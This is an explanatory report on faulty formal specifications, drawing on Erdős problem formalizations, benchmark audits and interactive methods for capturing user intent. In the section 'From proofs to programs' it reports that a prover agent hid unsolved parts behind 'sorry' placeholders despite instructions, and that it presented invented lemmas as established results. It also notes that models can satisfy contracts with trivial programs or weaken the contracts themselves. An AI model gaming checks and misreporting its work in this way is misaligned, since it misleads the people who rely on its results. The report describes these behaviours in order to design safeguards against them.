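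The effect of a missing or extra condition depends on the form of the statement:

| Mistake | "Every object that meets the conditions has this property" | "Some object meets the conditions" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | claims more, may be false | claims less, may be trivial |
| Extra condition | claims less, may be trivial | claims more, may be false |

The middle column matches the behaviour of preconditions, and the last column matches that of postconditions. Mathematics differs from programming in that a false theorem often has a disproof, whereas an infeasible contract produces only failed proofs. Provers usually search for both proofs and disproofs, so they can expose statements that claim too much as well as statements that claim too little. A proof or disproof of a flawed statement can look like a discovery until someone reads the statement closely.

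### The odd covering problem

Problem 7 in the standard list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems concerns covering systems, which are finite collections of classes that together contain every integer. A class such as "1 mod 4" contains every integer that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and 4 is its modulus. Mian and Siddique (2026), in *Kernel-Checked Exclusions for the Erdős–Selfridge Odd Covering Problem*, give the classic example: 0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4, 5 mod 6 and 7 mod 12. The first class contains the even numbers. Of the odd numbers up to 12, 0 mod 3 contains 3 and 9, 1 mod 4 contains 1 and 5, 5 mod 6 contains 11, and 7 mod 12 contains 7. The pattern repeats every 12 numbers, so the five classes together contain every integer.

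Erdős and John Selfridge asked whether a covering system can have moduli that are all odd, all different and all greater than 1. Nobody knew the answer in August 2026, when Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, included the problem in a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures. Yet the question becomes trivial if its author leaves out any one of the three conditions:

| Condition left out | A solution |
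|---|---|
| All odd | the five classes above |
| All different | 0 mod 3, 1 mod 3 and 2 mod 3 |
| All greater than 1 | 0 mod 1 |

Every integer leaves remainder 0 when divided by 1, so the single class 0 mod 1 covers all the integers. Its modulus is odd, and no modulus repeats because there is only one. A Lean statement that didn't exclude the modulus 1 would therefore be provable in a line or two. An author could easily forget this condition, because no mathematician would offer 0 mod 1 as an answer.

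English descriptions have such gaps too. Adamczewski and Bloom's one-line summary of the problem requires odd moduli greater than 1 but omits the condition that they must differ. Some mathematicians may consider that condition part of the term "covering system", but read literally, the summary allows the three classes with modulus 3. The benchmark treats the Lean statement, not the summary, as authoritative.

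The current Lean version is in Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection, and its definition excludes repeated moduli and the modulus 1. Mian and Siddique used this definition to prove that the moduli of any odd covering system must have a least common multiple above 10,000. A class with modulus n contains one integer in every n, so the reciprocals of the moduli must add up to at least 1. For example, the moduli 3, 5, 7 and 9 are not enough, because their reciprocals add up to about 0.79. The smallest odd number whose divisors above 1 have reciprocals adding up to at least 1 is 945, and further counting rules out that number and 22 others below 10,000.

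This is a good test of the definition, though, as they say, it is not progress on the open question. If the definition allowed the modulus 1, the theorem would be false, because 0 mod 1 has a least common multiple of 1. They also checked that the classic covering system satisfies the assumptions of their more general lemmas, so those lemmas are not vacuous.

### Auditing a collection with proofs and disproofs

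*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on the collection, counts 7,559 statements: 1,642 open conjectures, 2,923 solved research problems, and 2,994 supporting statements, such as textbook results and tests. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics.

The paper sorts these errors into three levels. At the translation level, the informal text was accurate and explicit, and the person or AI system that formalized it made the mistake. At the underspecified level, the text was accurate but left out details. At the source level, the text itself was not what its author intended.

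| Level | Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Lean reads the notation differently from what the author expected | 9 | 3% |
| Translation | Lean's numbers or operations behave differently from what the author expected | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | wrong quantifier or connective, or a dropped condition | 140 | 48% |
| Underspecified | a convention that the text took for granted | 23 | 8% |
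| Source | the problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | 5% |
| Source | a mathematical error in the original | 1 | 0.3% |

Translation errors make up 87% of the errors that people found. The errors that remain may be distributed differently, since an error in a source is harder for a Lean expert to notice.

A misplaced bracket can make a hard problem trivial. The question in Erdős 1054 is whether the ratio f(n)/n takes arbitrarily large values, where f(n) is a whole number defined for each n. A misplaced bracket in the Lean version changed the question to whether the ratio is infinite for infinitely many n. The answer was trivially no, because a ratio of two positive whole numbers is always finite.

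Another error concerned polynomials with only odd coefficients, such as x² + x + 1. The definition required every coefficient to be odd, but in Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the definition. The corrected version checks coefficients only up to the degree.

The Lean version of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green was false because it missed an unstated convention. Take two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. Green asked whether some number from the first set plus some number from the second must be composite, meaning a product of two smaller whole numbers. He meant the question for large N, but the Lean version covered every N. It fails for N = 1, where both sets can be {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

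Automated provers help find such errors. They regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the collection, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the results mainly reveals faulty statements. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also runs on new submissions before the maintainers accept them. The collection also contains 2,144 test statements, which should be provable if the definitions are right. A test that x² + x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition.

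The audit still misses errors. After releasing a fixed set of 100 problems, the maintainers checked all of them and found 14 unfaithful statements. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the intended problem, four were unprovable as written, and three were too weak. None of AlphaProof's runs on this set had produced a disproof, even of the four unprovable statements. A prover can expose an error only if it finds a proof or disproof, and a person must then notice that the result is suspicious.

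### When the original question is wrong

Formalization can also change the informal question. Erdős 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k that has whole-number coefficients and can't be factored. The original text asked whether there are infinitely many n for which f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides f(n).

For k = 3, this would require that no prime at all divide f(n), so f(n) would have to be 1 or −1, which can happen for only finitely many n. Larger degrees can fail too. Consider

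f(n) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) + 8.

This polynomial has degree 5 and can't be factored. The product of five consecutive integers is always divisible by 120, and therefore by 2³, so f(n) is too. This means f(n) is never 3-power-free, and the answer to the literal question is no.

The informal version gained three conditions after several attempts to write the problem in Lean. The degree must be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and for each prime p there must be some n for which p^(k − 2) does not divide f(n). The last condition excludes the polynomial above. Checking only whether the Lean text matched the English would have left the flawed question unchanged.

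Erdős 728 is the only mathematical error in the table. Given positive numbers ε and C, the problem is to find positive whole numbers a, b and n such that a and b exceed εn, a + b exceeds n + C log n, and a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. (The factorial k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.) As written, the problem is easily solved by n = 1, a = k and b = k + 1 for any whole number k larger than ε. The inequalities hold because log 1 is 0, and k!(k + 1)! always divides (2k)!. For k = 3, 144 divides 720. The corrected version restricts ε to small values and adds an upper limit on a + b just above the lower one. This limit rules out n = 1, because a + b would have to be less than 1.

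The source and the Lean file for Erdős 124 each contained a mistake, and the two were unrelated. The problem asks when every large whole number is a sum of powers of certain given numbers. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, on the Lean statement, and Aristotle found a short proof within hours.

The mistake in the source was Erdős's own. He stated the problem in three papers, and in two of them he left out a condition that makes it much harder. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result. In an online discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, accepted the proof as a correct answer to a question Erdős had asked, but wrote that it appears to have no bearing on the harder version in a 1996 paper. Bloom suggested that Erdős, who died in 1996, may have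 miswritten the later versions, but called this pure speculation.

The mistake in the Lean file was an unintended extra condition. It made the statement weaker than even the easy version, so a proof that relied on it would have settled less than Erdős asked. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof did not use the condition, so the result holds without it. Anyone can test whether a proof relies on a condition by deleting the condition and checking the proof again, but this test could not have revealed the condition missing from Erdős's papers.

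### Correct answers to unintended questions

Even familiar terms can have several readings. The density of a set of whole numbers is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it, measured among the numbers up to N as N grows. For numbers with an odd number of binary digits (1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31 and so on), this share keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. The set therefore has no natural density, but its lower density is 1/3 and its upper density is 2/3.

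The first part of Erdős 741 starts with a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density. It asks whether A can always be split into two parts that each have the same property. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe AlphaProof Nexus, an AI agent that searches for Lean proofs, and its results on this problem. The answer depends on the reading:

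| Meaning of "density" | Answer |
|---|---|
| Natural density | no |
| Upper density | yes |
| Lower density | unknown |

The agent settled the natural-density version first, which led to the informal problem being changed to specify upper density. Erdős 125 was similarly corrected from "density" to "lower density", and the agent solved the corrected version as well. It settled 9 of the 353 formal statements it attempted, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that those nine come from seven problems, only four of which it unambiguously resolved.

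Informal work has this problem too. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave 700 open Erdős problems to Aletheia, an AI agent that writes its proofs in English. Mathematicians marked 200 of its answers as definitely right or wrong. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these answered the question Erdős had meant. In most of the other 50, Aletheia misread a technical term because it didn't have the definitions from Bloom's website.

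Many of those 50 answers were trivial, which made them look suspicious, but a substantial proof can also answer the wrong question. Aletheia's solution to Erdős 75 was not trivial, but outside experts then told Feng and colleagues that the question on the website was not the intended one. The website had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős, where it was already flawed.

When a prover solves few faithful statements, most of its apparent successes come from faulty ones. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 open problems in a collection have faulty statements. A prover that settles half of the faulty statements and 1% of the rest produces 25 results about faulty statements and about 10 about faithful ones. A stronger prover that settles 20% of the faithful statements produces 190 results about them, and the results about faulty statements become a small minority. The faulty statements may also become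 harder to spot, because a surprising solution is no longer a sign that something is wrong.

### What a faulty benchmark measures

Faulty statements also distort measurements of AI systems. MiniF2F is a set of 488 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, that researchers have long used to compare provers. Each problem has an English version and a formal version. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found mismatches between the English and Lean versions of more than half the problems. Sixteen Lean statements were unprovable, for instance because of missing brackets or a wrong library function. Many others were easier than the original problem. Some covered only non-negative numbers when the English version covered all real numbers, and others included the answer that a contestant would have to find.

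They then tested complete systems, in which one model translates the English problem into Lean and another proves the Lean statement. The table shows how the best pair, Kimina as translator and Goedel-V2-7B as prover, scored on the test half of the set. Both are small models by today's standards.

| Version of miniF2F | Any verified proof counts | Only proofs of the original problem count |
|---|---|---|
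| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected | 74.2% | 69.7% |

On the original set, more than a third of the apparent successes did not solve the competition problem. Correcting the statements made the set slightly harder but closed most of the gap between apparent and actual successes. The scores date from 2025, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that provers now routinely solve more than 99% of miniF2F. The original set still contains the flawed statements, so a near-perfect score on it includes some simplified problems.

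Automated judges had hidden some of the translation errors. With 128 attempts per problem, a translator called Herald scored about 97% according to a judge that translates each statement back into English and compares the texts. When people checked the results, the figure was about 66%. The number of attempts made a great difference, as the results for the test half show:

| Translator | Attempts | Automated judge | People |
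|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The judge was stricter than people when the system had one attempt at a translation but more lenient when it had 128, probably because repeated attempts give faulty translations more chances to get past the judge. If a judge wrongly accepts 3% of faulty translations, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 128 faulty translations is 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98%. A judge that works well on single attempts can therefore be a very poor filter for a system that keeps trying until a translation passes.

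### Fixing the statement before the proof exists

One safeguard is to use a statement that other people wrote and reviewed before anyone had a proof. Whoever finds the proof then can't adjust the statement to fit it, deliberately or by accident.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture stated that a map defined by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant of its derivatives is a non-zero constant. A disproof like this would be worthless if the Lean statement claimed more than the conjecture does. For example, the conjecture is easy to refute in arithmetic modulo 3, where x − x³ has derivative 1 − 3x² = 1 but sends 0, 1 and 2 all to 0, so it has no inverse. A Lean statement that did not exclude such number systems would have this one-line counterexample. But the conjecture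 was already in Formal Conjectures, and a Lean proof confirmed that the new counterexample refutes that existing statement.

OpenAI did the same for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It proved that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This establishes two of the four alternatives in the official description of the Millennium Prize problem. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI's Lean statement is the one from the collection, changed only in technical details such as imports and notation.

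An older statement can still be wrong, as the 291 corrections show. Its age rules out only one cause of error, and other errors have to be found by careful reading. Of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 came from Formal Conjectures and AI systems formalized the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI warned in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that they might still contain errors and said the research group was seeking further expert review.

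A statement's meaning depends on definitions elsewhere, so a submission could change the meaning without changing the text. For example, if a submission redefined "odd" to include every number, the classic covering system would prove the unchanged text of Erdős 7. FrontierMath Erdős therefore uses Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator accepts a proof only if the statement and every definition it depends on are identical to trusted copies.

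Small tests can help catch errors when an AI system writes the formal statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini formalize 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Before attempting a question, their agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the first few terms of the sequence correctly. The agent proved 44 conjectures that people then confirmed were correctly formalized and new.

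The tests did not remove every error. Tom Adamczewski later used the same statements to evaluate other models. In a mailing-list thread, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), a reader rejected one claimed disproof because it confused two different sequences. Adamczewski agreed that people should check such claims by hand, explaining that the models only try to prove the formal statement they receive.

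### From proofs to programs

Similarly, a language model that has to produce a verified program can pass with any program the contract admits, and the easiest one to find may be useless. Returning 0 satisfied the contract for the ladder task, and compression and decompression functions that return their input unchanged satisfy the round-trip theorem for a compression library. If the model can edit the contract, another easy option is to weaken it until the program verifies.

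Provers show how models behave when a problem is too hard. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined an agent's most promising failed attempts on a sample of problems. The agent frequently put the whole difficulty into one helper lemma, which restated the original problem in slightly different words, and left its proof as "sorry". It did this even when told not to. In other attempts, it relied on lemmas that it had made up but described as established results.

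None of these attempts counted as a success, because the final proof must not contain "sorry". Program verification tools have similar placeholders, including the "admit" setting that left parts of libcrux unchecked. A project that lets a model write verified code needs an automatic check that rejects such placeholders.

Models can also exploit a question that leaves the form of the answer open. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, and the Lean version leaves one blank for the number and another for the proof. A model could fill the first blank with a formula that just means "the smallest number with this property". The proof would then be easy, but nobody would have learned the number. Lean can check the proof but, as *Formal Conjectures* points out, not whether the answer is meaningful. A contract that repeats what the code does has the same flaw, since the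 code will verify even if it has bugs.

The safeguards for theorems also apply fairly directly to programs. Someone other than the model can write and review the contract first, and a tool can check that the model has not changed the contract or the definitions it uses. Developers can also test a contract the way provers test a conjecture, by giving a model only the contract and asking for the simplest program that verifies. If a sorting contract requires only ascending order, the model may well return the empty list every time, which makes the missing clause obvious.

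This audit works best on contracts that an absurd program could satisfy. Given the search contract that accepts any match, the model may return an ordinary binary search, which a reviewer would have little reason to question.

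## Asking the user, and why no machine can replace the answer

Every check described so far compares a specification with something else, such as a set of examples, a reference or a description in English. Someone had to supply it, and it can be wrong too, so a person must eventually judge whether the specification is right. In his 2026 article, Lahiri argues that only the user can determine this.

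### Why a proof cannot reach intent

A proof relates two formal objects, such as a program and a contract. The user's intent is not a formal object, so no proof can show that the contract matches it. Writing the intent down in logic produces another specification, and even if the contract provably matches that specification, the specification may not match the intent.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem using two sets of programs: S, those the specification allows, and U, those the user would accept. A verifier can check whether a program is in S but not whether it is in U, because only the user knows U. Many users can't read the code, so they may not be able to check whether it is in U either.

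Supporters of verification have long accepted this limit. Edsger Dijkstra, who spent much of his career arguing for proofs of programs, separated two problems in his 1988 essay "On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science". The correctness problem is how to build something that meets a specification, and the "pleasantness problem" is whether people would like to have it. He thought symbol manipulation could solve the first, but that the second needed psychology and experiment.

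Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read it, discuss it and use it, whereas nobody wants to read the long, dull proof of an ordinary program. They added that requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, whatever its readers think. Proof checkers have since weakened the first objection, because a machine can check a proof that nobody wants to read, but they don't affect the second.

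In "The Limits of Correctness" (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a so-called proof of correctness shows only that a program is consistent with a model of the world, and that computer science has no theory of how such models relate to the world itself. In October 1960, for example, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. A program could have caused that alarm while meeting its specification, if the people who wrote the specification had not thought of the moon.

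In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), James Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do, because that has to be determined by observation. Ten computer scientists protested in a letter that the article misrepresented their field. Defenders of verification generally answer that their proofs depend on stated assumptions, as calculations do in other branches of engineering. This is a good answer to Fetzer, but in giving it they concede Smith's point, because someone still has to judge the assumptions.

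The argument rules out a proof that a specification is faithful, but people can still gather evidence that it is. A contract that has accepted 80 right answers and rejected 50 plausible wrong ones deserves more trust than an untested one. Verification can also reduce how much people have to check. The contract for sorting, for example, needs only two clauses, which cover every sorting program, however complicated its code. Reviewing the contract should therefore be easier than reviewing the code, as long as people understand the contract.

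### How well people read formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested this for linear temporal logic, which describes behaviour over time with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Engineers use it to specify hardware and robots. Participants, who had all studied or used the logic before, translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

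| Participants | Errors when reading formulas | Errors when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Participants were better at reading formulas than writing them, which supports the idea that people should review specifications rather than write them. But some errors occurred in both tasks. One formula meant "if the red light is on, it will be on three steps later". Because it did not begin with "always", it applied only to the first moment, so if the light was off at the start, anything could happen afterwards. Sixteen participants read it as a rule for every moment. Leaving out "always" was also the most common writing mistake. A reviewer who mentally supplies the missing word will approve a formula that is too weak.

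Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, set a harder task. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting a red robot. Each participant judged 30 specifications for the blue team's movements. There were three possible answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- It is invalid because no plan can meet it.
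- It is invalid because some plan that meets it loses.

In this report's terms, the second answer means the specification is infeasible, and the third means it allows plans the user would reject.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing at random among the three answers. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were right more than half the time on valid specifications, but less than half the time on those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the specification allowed.

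Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as decision trees and some as indented English text. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident in their answers, and just as confident when wrong as when right.

The participants had only just learned the game, and a working engineer would know the system better. The task required them to work out both the meaning of a specification and its consequences. Older studies that Siu and colleagues summarize found a similar decline as questions became harder. Students in a course on the specification language Z correctly interpreted 89% of symbols, 79% of logical implications, and 63% of operations that the specification left incomplete.

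Contracts for ordinary programs may be more familiar, but the available evidence suggests that programmers still judge them poorly and with too much confidence. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well people understood Python postconditions that language models had written.

The wording of a formula affects how well people understand it. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. One talk there described an experiment in which 181 people read Boolean formulas, which combine statements with "and", "or" and "not". Removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most. The researchers wrote a program that rewrites formulas in this way, and a second experiment with 57 people provided strong evidence that it improved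 comprehension.

There is also evidence that people without training can use formal logic. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no background in logic used temporal-logic queries to ask how an AI agent behaves in traffic. They understood the results accurately, though they made some mistakes, such as confusing "behind" with "in front of". They could keep experimenting with the system while answering the questions, which may be why they did so much better than the people who judged the capture-the-flag specifications. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people examples of what a specification allows.

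### Asking about one case at a time

A system can also ask the user about particular inputs and outputs, so that the user never has to read a formula. TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe, does this for ordinary code:

1. The user describes a function in English.
2. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected output.
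3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and looks for the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
4. It shows the user that test and asks whether the output is right. The user can also answer that the input is invalid.
5. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer and repeats the process with the next test.

TiCoder scores each test by counting the programs that pass it and the programs that fail it, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. The score is 1 when half the programs pass, because either answer from the user removes half of them, and 0 when every program passes, because the answer would not help choose among them.

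Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for the shared elements of two lists. Suppose the model has written four programs:

| Program returns | For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| each shared value once | [2, 3] | [2] |
| every element of the first list that is also in the second | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
| as many copies of each value as both lists contain | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
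| values in the same position in both lists | [] | [2] |

One test expects [2, 3] for the first pair of lists. Three programs pass and one fails, so the test scores 1/3. Another test expects [2, 2] for the second pair. Two programs pass and two fail, so this test scores 1 and TiCoder asks about it first. If the user says that [2, 2] is wrong, TiCoder discards both programs that keep repeats. The test on the first pair now separates the two that remain, and if the user approves [2, 3], only the first program is left.

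If the user had approved [2, 2] instead, TiCoder would have had to ask another question to distinguish the second and third programs. They agree on both pairs of lists, but given [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3], one returns [2, 2, 3] and the other returns [2, 3].

The answers only help to choose among the programs the model has written. If all of them mishandle empty lists in the same way, no test with an empty list will distinguish them, so the user will never get a question about it. Approving a test can also exclude programs the user would accept. A user who approves [2, 3] may be equally happy with [3, 2], but TiCoder discards any program that returns the elements in that order.

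### What happened when people answered the questions

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people. Lahiri's article calls them professional developers, but the original paper lists nine as academics. In each of three tasks, participants used a different assistant to try to find the one correct program among five suggestions. One assistant only showed all five programs. Another first asked whether two tests were right, and the third asked for the correct outputs of two tests.

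| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks whether each test is right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks for each output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The increase from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the increase to 64% and the differences in time were not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced the reported mental load. Each participant used each assistant only once, so every row is based on about 15 attempts. Participants who answered the questions correctly had only three or four programs left to compare. That probably accounts for some of the improvement, but TiCoder is meant to narrow the choice.

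In one task, the correct output was the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] was 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. Some people who approved 0 might well have approved 3 if the model had proposed it. This resembles the tendency to answer "valid" in the capture-the-flag study. In another task, however, everyone rejected a wrong output that the model had proposed.

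A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question.

Larger experiments avoid this problem by simulating the user. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, by Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, a reference program answered every question correctly. The system's first suggestion was correct for 48% of problems with no questions, 70% with one question, and 85% with up to five. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are best read as an upper limit for that model and set of problems.

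### Finding a formula through questions

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) use similar questions to find a temporal-logic formula. Their system generates all formulas up to a certain size and keeps those that fit the user's answers so far. It then looks for a sequence of events on which its current best guess and another candidate disagree, meaning that one formula accepts the sequence and the other rejects it. If it finds one, it asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. If there is none, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the system drops the other candidate without asking.

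In their example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point, the system's best guess requires only that every pickup be followed later by a delivery. To compare this guess with another candidate formula, the system asks the user about the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver". The sequence satisfies the guess, because a delivery follows both pickups. The user rejects it, because the robot picked up a second object before delivering the first. The system then adopts the other candidate, which turns out to be the intended formula.

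The whole process took 16 questions about sequences, and would have taken 20 without the user's hint that a delivery should follow a pickup. In tests on 36 formulas, the system always found the right one when it compared its guess with all the rivals. In tests that allowed any sequence of events, it needed an average of 6.2 questions beyond the ten sequences it started with, even with up to 5.1 million candidates.

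The proof that this method works assumes that the intended formula is among the candidates and that the user labels every sequence correctly. One wrong label could permanently eliminate the right formula. These tests used a simulated user, so they do not measure how often people would make mistakes.

### Specifications that read like English

A general rule covers every case, not just the ones the user was asked about, but the user has to understand it. Councilman and colleagues try to make such rules readable with a formal language that resembles English. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs for Ansible, a tool that configures remote computers from a central one.

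Suppose a user asks for a program to copy a file from one location to another. This could mean copying it within the remote computer, from the controller to the remote computer, or the other way round. Councilman and colleagues meant a copy within the remote computer, but all six language models they tried copied from the controller. A query in their language has to name the computer each time, so the user can see which one is meant. For example, it might begin "move file from remote", followed by the location.

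The language also hides details that the user may not know. On the Debian operating system, the package for the Python library numpy is called "python3-numpy". The query is just "install numpy", and Astrogator looks up the package name in a knowledge base. The user doesn't have to approve an unfamiliar name, but an expert has to check the knowledge base. Astrogator rejected seven correct programs because its knowledge base required a web address to end in ".git", although the address also works without it.

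For 21 tasks, the six models wrote 1,260 programs, of which 334 were correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct ones (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). About 80% of the programs it accepted were therefore correct, compared with 27% of all programs.

Some of Astrogator's mistakes show how a clear English sentence can mislead. One query asks for a file to be created if it does not exist. Most readers would assume that an existing file should stay as it is. Astrogator accepted four programs that overwrote the file every time, because the query covers only the case where the file is missing and Astrogator allows extra actions. It also accepted three programs that restarted the computer whether or not it needed a restart. This is the one-way implication again, but the English query has no unfamiliar symbol to alert the reader. Councilman and colleagues suggest treating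 such a query as if it also told the program to leave an existing file alone.

Of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted, 61 would have worked under extra assumptions, such as that a certain user account exists. Astrogator lists these assumptions so that the user can reject unreasonable ones, but nobody reviewed the lists in the experiment, and the researchers wrote all the queries. The experiment therefore tested how well the verifier works, but not whether ordinary users would understand the queries they approve.

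Even short sentences can have two readings. Greenman and colleagues used "Blue will turn on" to mean that a blue light is on now or will be on later. Several participants took it to mean that the light is off now and will come on, which is just as reasonable. If a formal language gave that sentence a fixed meaning, some users would approve it because they took it to mean something else.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) lets people write requests in ordinary English instead of a special language. A model translates the user's request into a formula, and the system describes the formula in English. The user either accepts the description or explains what is wrong, and the model tries again. The process resembles claimcheck, except that the user, not a model, judges the description.

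In one example, the request is that a window blind stay closed for the next five minutes, but the first formula only requires it to be closed at some point within 300 seconds. The mistake is obvious in the English description but hard to see in the formula, where "at some point" and "throughout" are each a single letter. The model corrects the formula after one comment.

On 500 requirements, this process raised the accuracy of strong models from about 89% to between 98.0% and 99.2%. One much weaker model improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%, because it couldn't use the corrections. Ye and Yin also report that a user study of 280 sessions supported the method's reliability.

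Participants in the capture-the-flag study, where English did not help, had a much harder task. They had to work out whether a set of rules guaranteed a win, while someone checking the description of the blind only has to recognize what they asked for. Recognizing a request doesn't require predicting its consequences, so a user could approve an accurate description of a rule and still be surprised by what it allows.

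### Intent that is not settled yet

These methods all assume that the user has an answer to give. Ye and Yin argue that people often leave out thresholds and conditions, and would correct the omission as soon as they saw what it led to. In that case, the user already had the intent before being asked and just hadn't expressed it.

Sometimes the user has never thought about the case. Someone who asks for a gift card with a $500 limit may have no view on a bonus that takes the balance to $500.01. Until they decide, programs that differ only on this point are not clearly inside or outside U, and a specification that settles the point is neither faithful nor unfaithful. Asking the user makes them decide, much as attempts to formalize Erdős 978 led mathematicians to revise the problem.

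The user's decision may depend on how the system asks the question. If people are inclined to approve whatever they see, a system that proposes accepting the $495.01 load may get a different specification from one that proposes refusing it. Asking the user to choose between the two outcomes would avoid favouring either. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest having people choose the valid specification from several instead of approving or rejecting a single one.

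A user may also change their mind after seeing a few more cases. The system that Roy and Huang describe assumes a fixed target, so if it is given labels from both before and after the change, it could produce a formula that matches neither view, or no formula at all.

At the Dagstuhl seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Systems described formalization as gradually reducing uncertainty, not translating something already complete. He presented preliminary results from a study that gave people and AI systems the same task, designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The AI systems often settled details too early and let errors spread from one step to the next. He called some of their output "specifictions" because it looked like a specification but did not do the job of one. The people kept reformulating the problem until its meaning was stable, and only then formalized it.

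The seminar's participants disagreed about what counts as a specification. Some meant a description of how a program should behave, while others included nearly everything that developers produce, even code. For software built by prompting a model, one group treated the whole history of prompts and feedback, until the user accepts the result, as the specification. This definition fits how intent develops during a project, but the user's final acceptance covers only the behaviour they have seen.

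### Users who want different things

A program usually has more than one user. Chechik and colleagues report that one group at the seminar described validation as making sure that a formal model matches the real world or the mental models of stakeholders, the people with an interest in the system. This description leaves open what to do when stakeholders' mental models differ.

One program can sometimes satisfy two users who want different things. If one user wants records with equal numbers to stay in their original order after sorting and another doesn't care, every program the first user accepts also suits the second, although a program that ignores the original order might be slightly faster.

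In other cases, no program can satisfy every user. If two users interpret "remove duplicates" in the two different ways, no output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] is right for both. A feasibility check can find the conflict, and the methods in this section can turn it into a concrete question, but someone with the authority to decide has to answer it.

They could also offer both behaviours and let each caller select one with an extra input. A single contract can then be faithful for both users, provided they agree on what happens when a caller selects neither.
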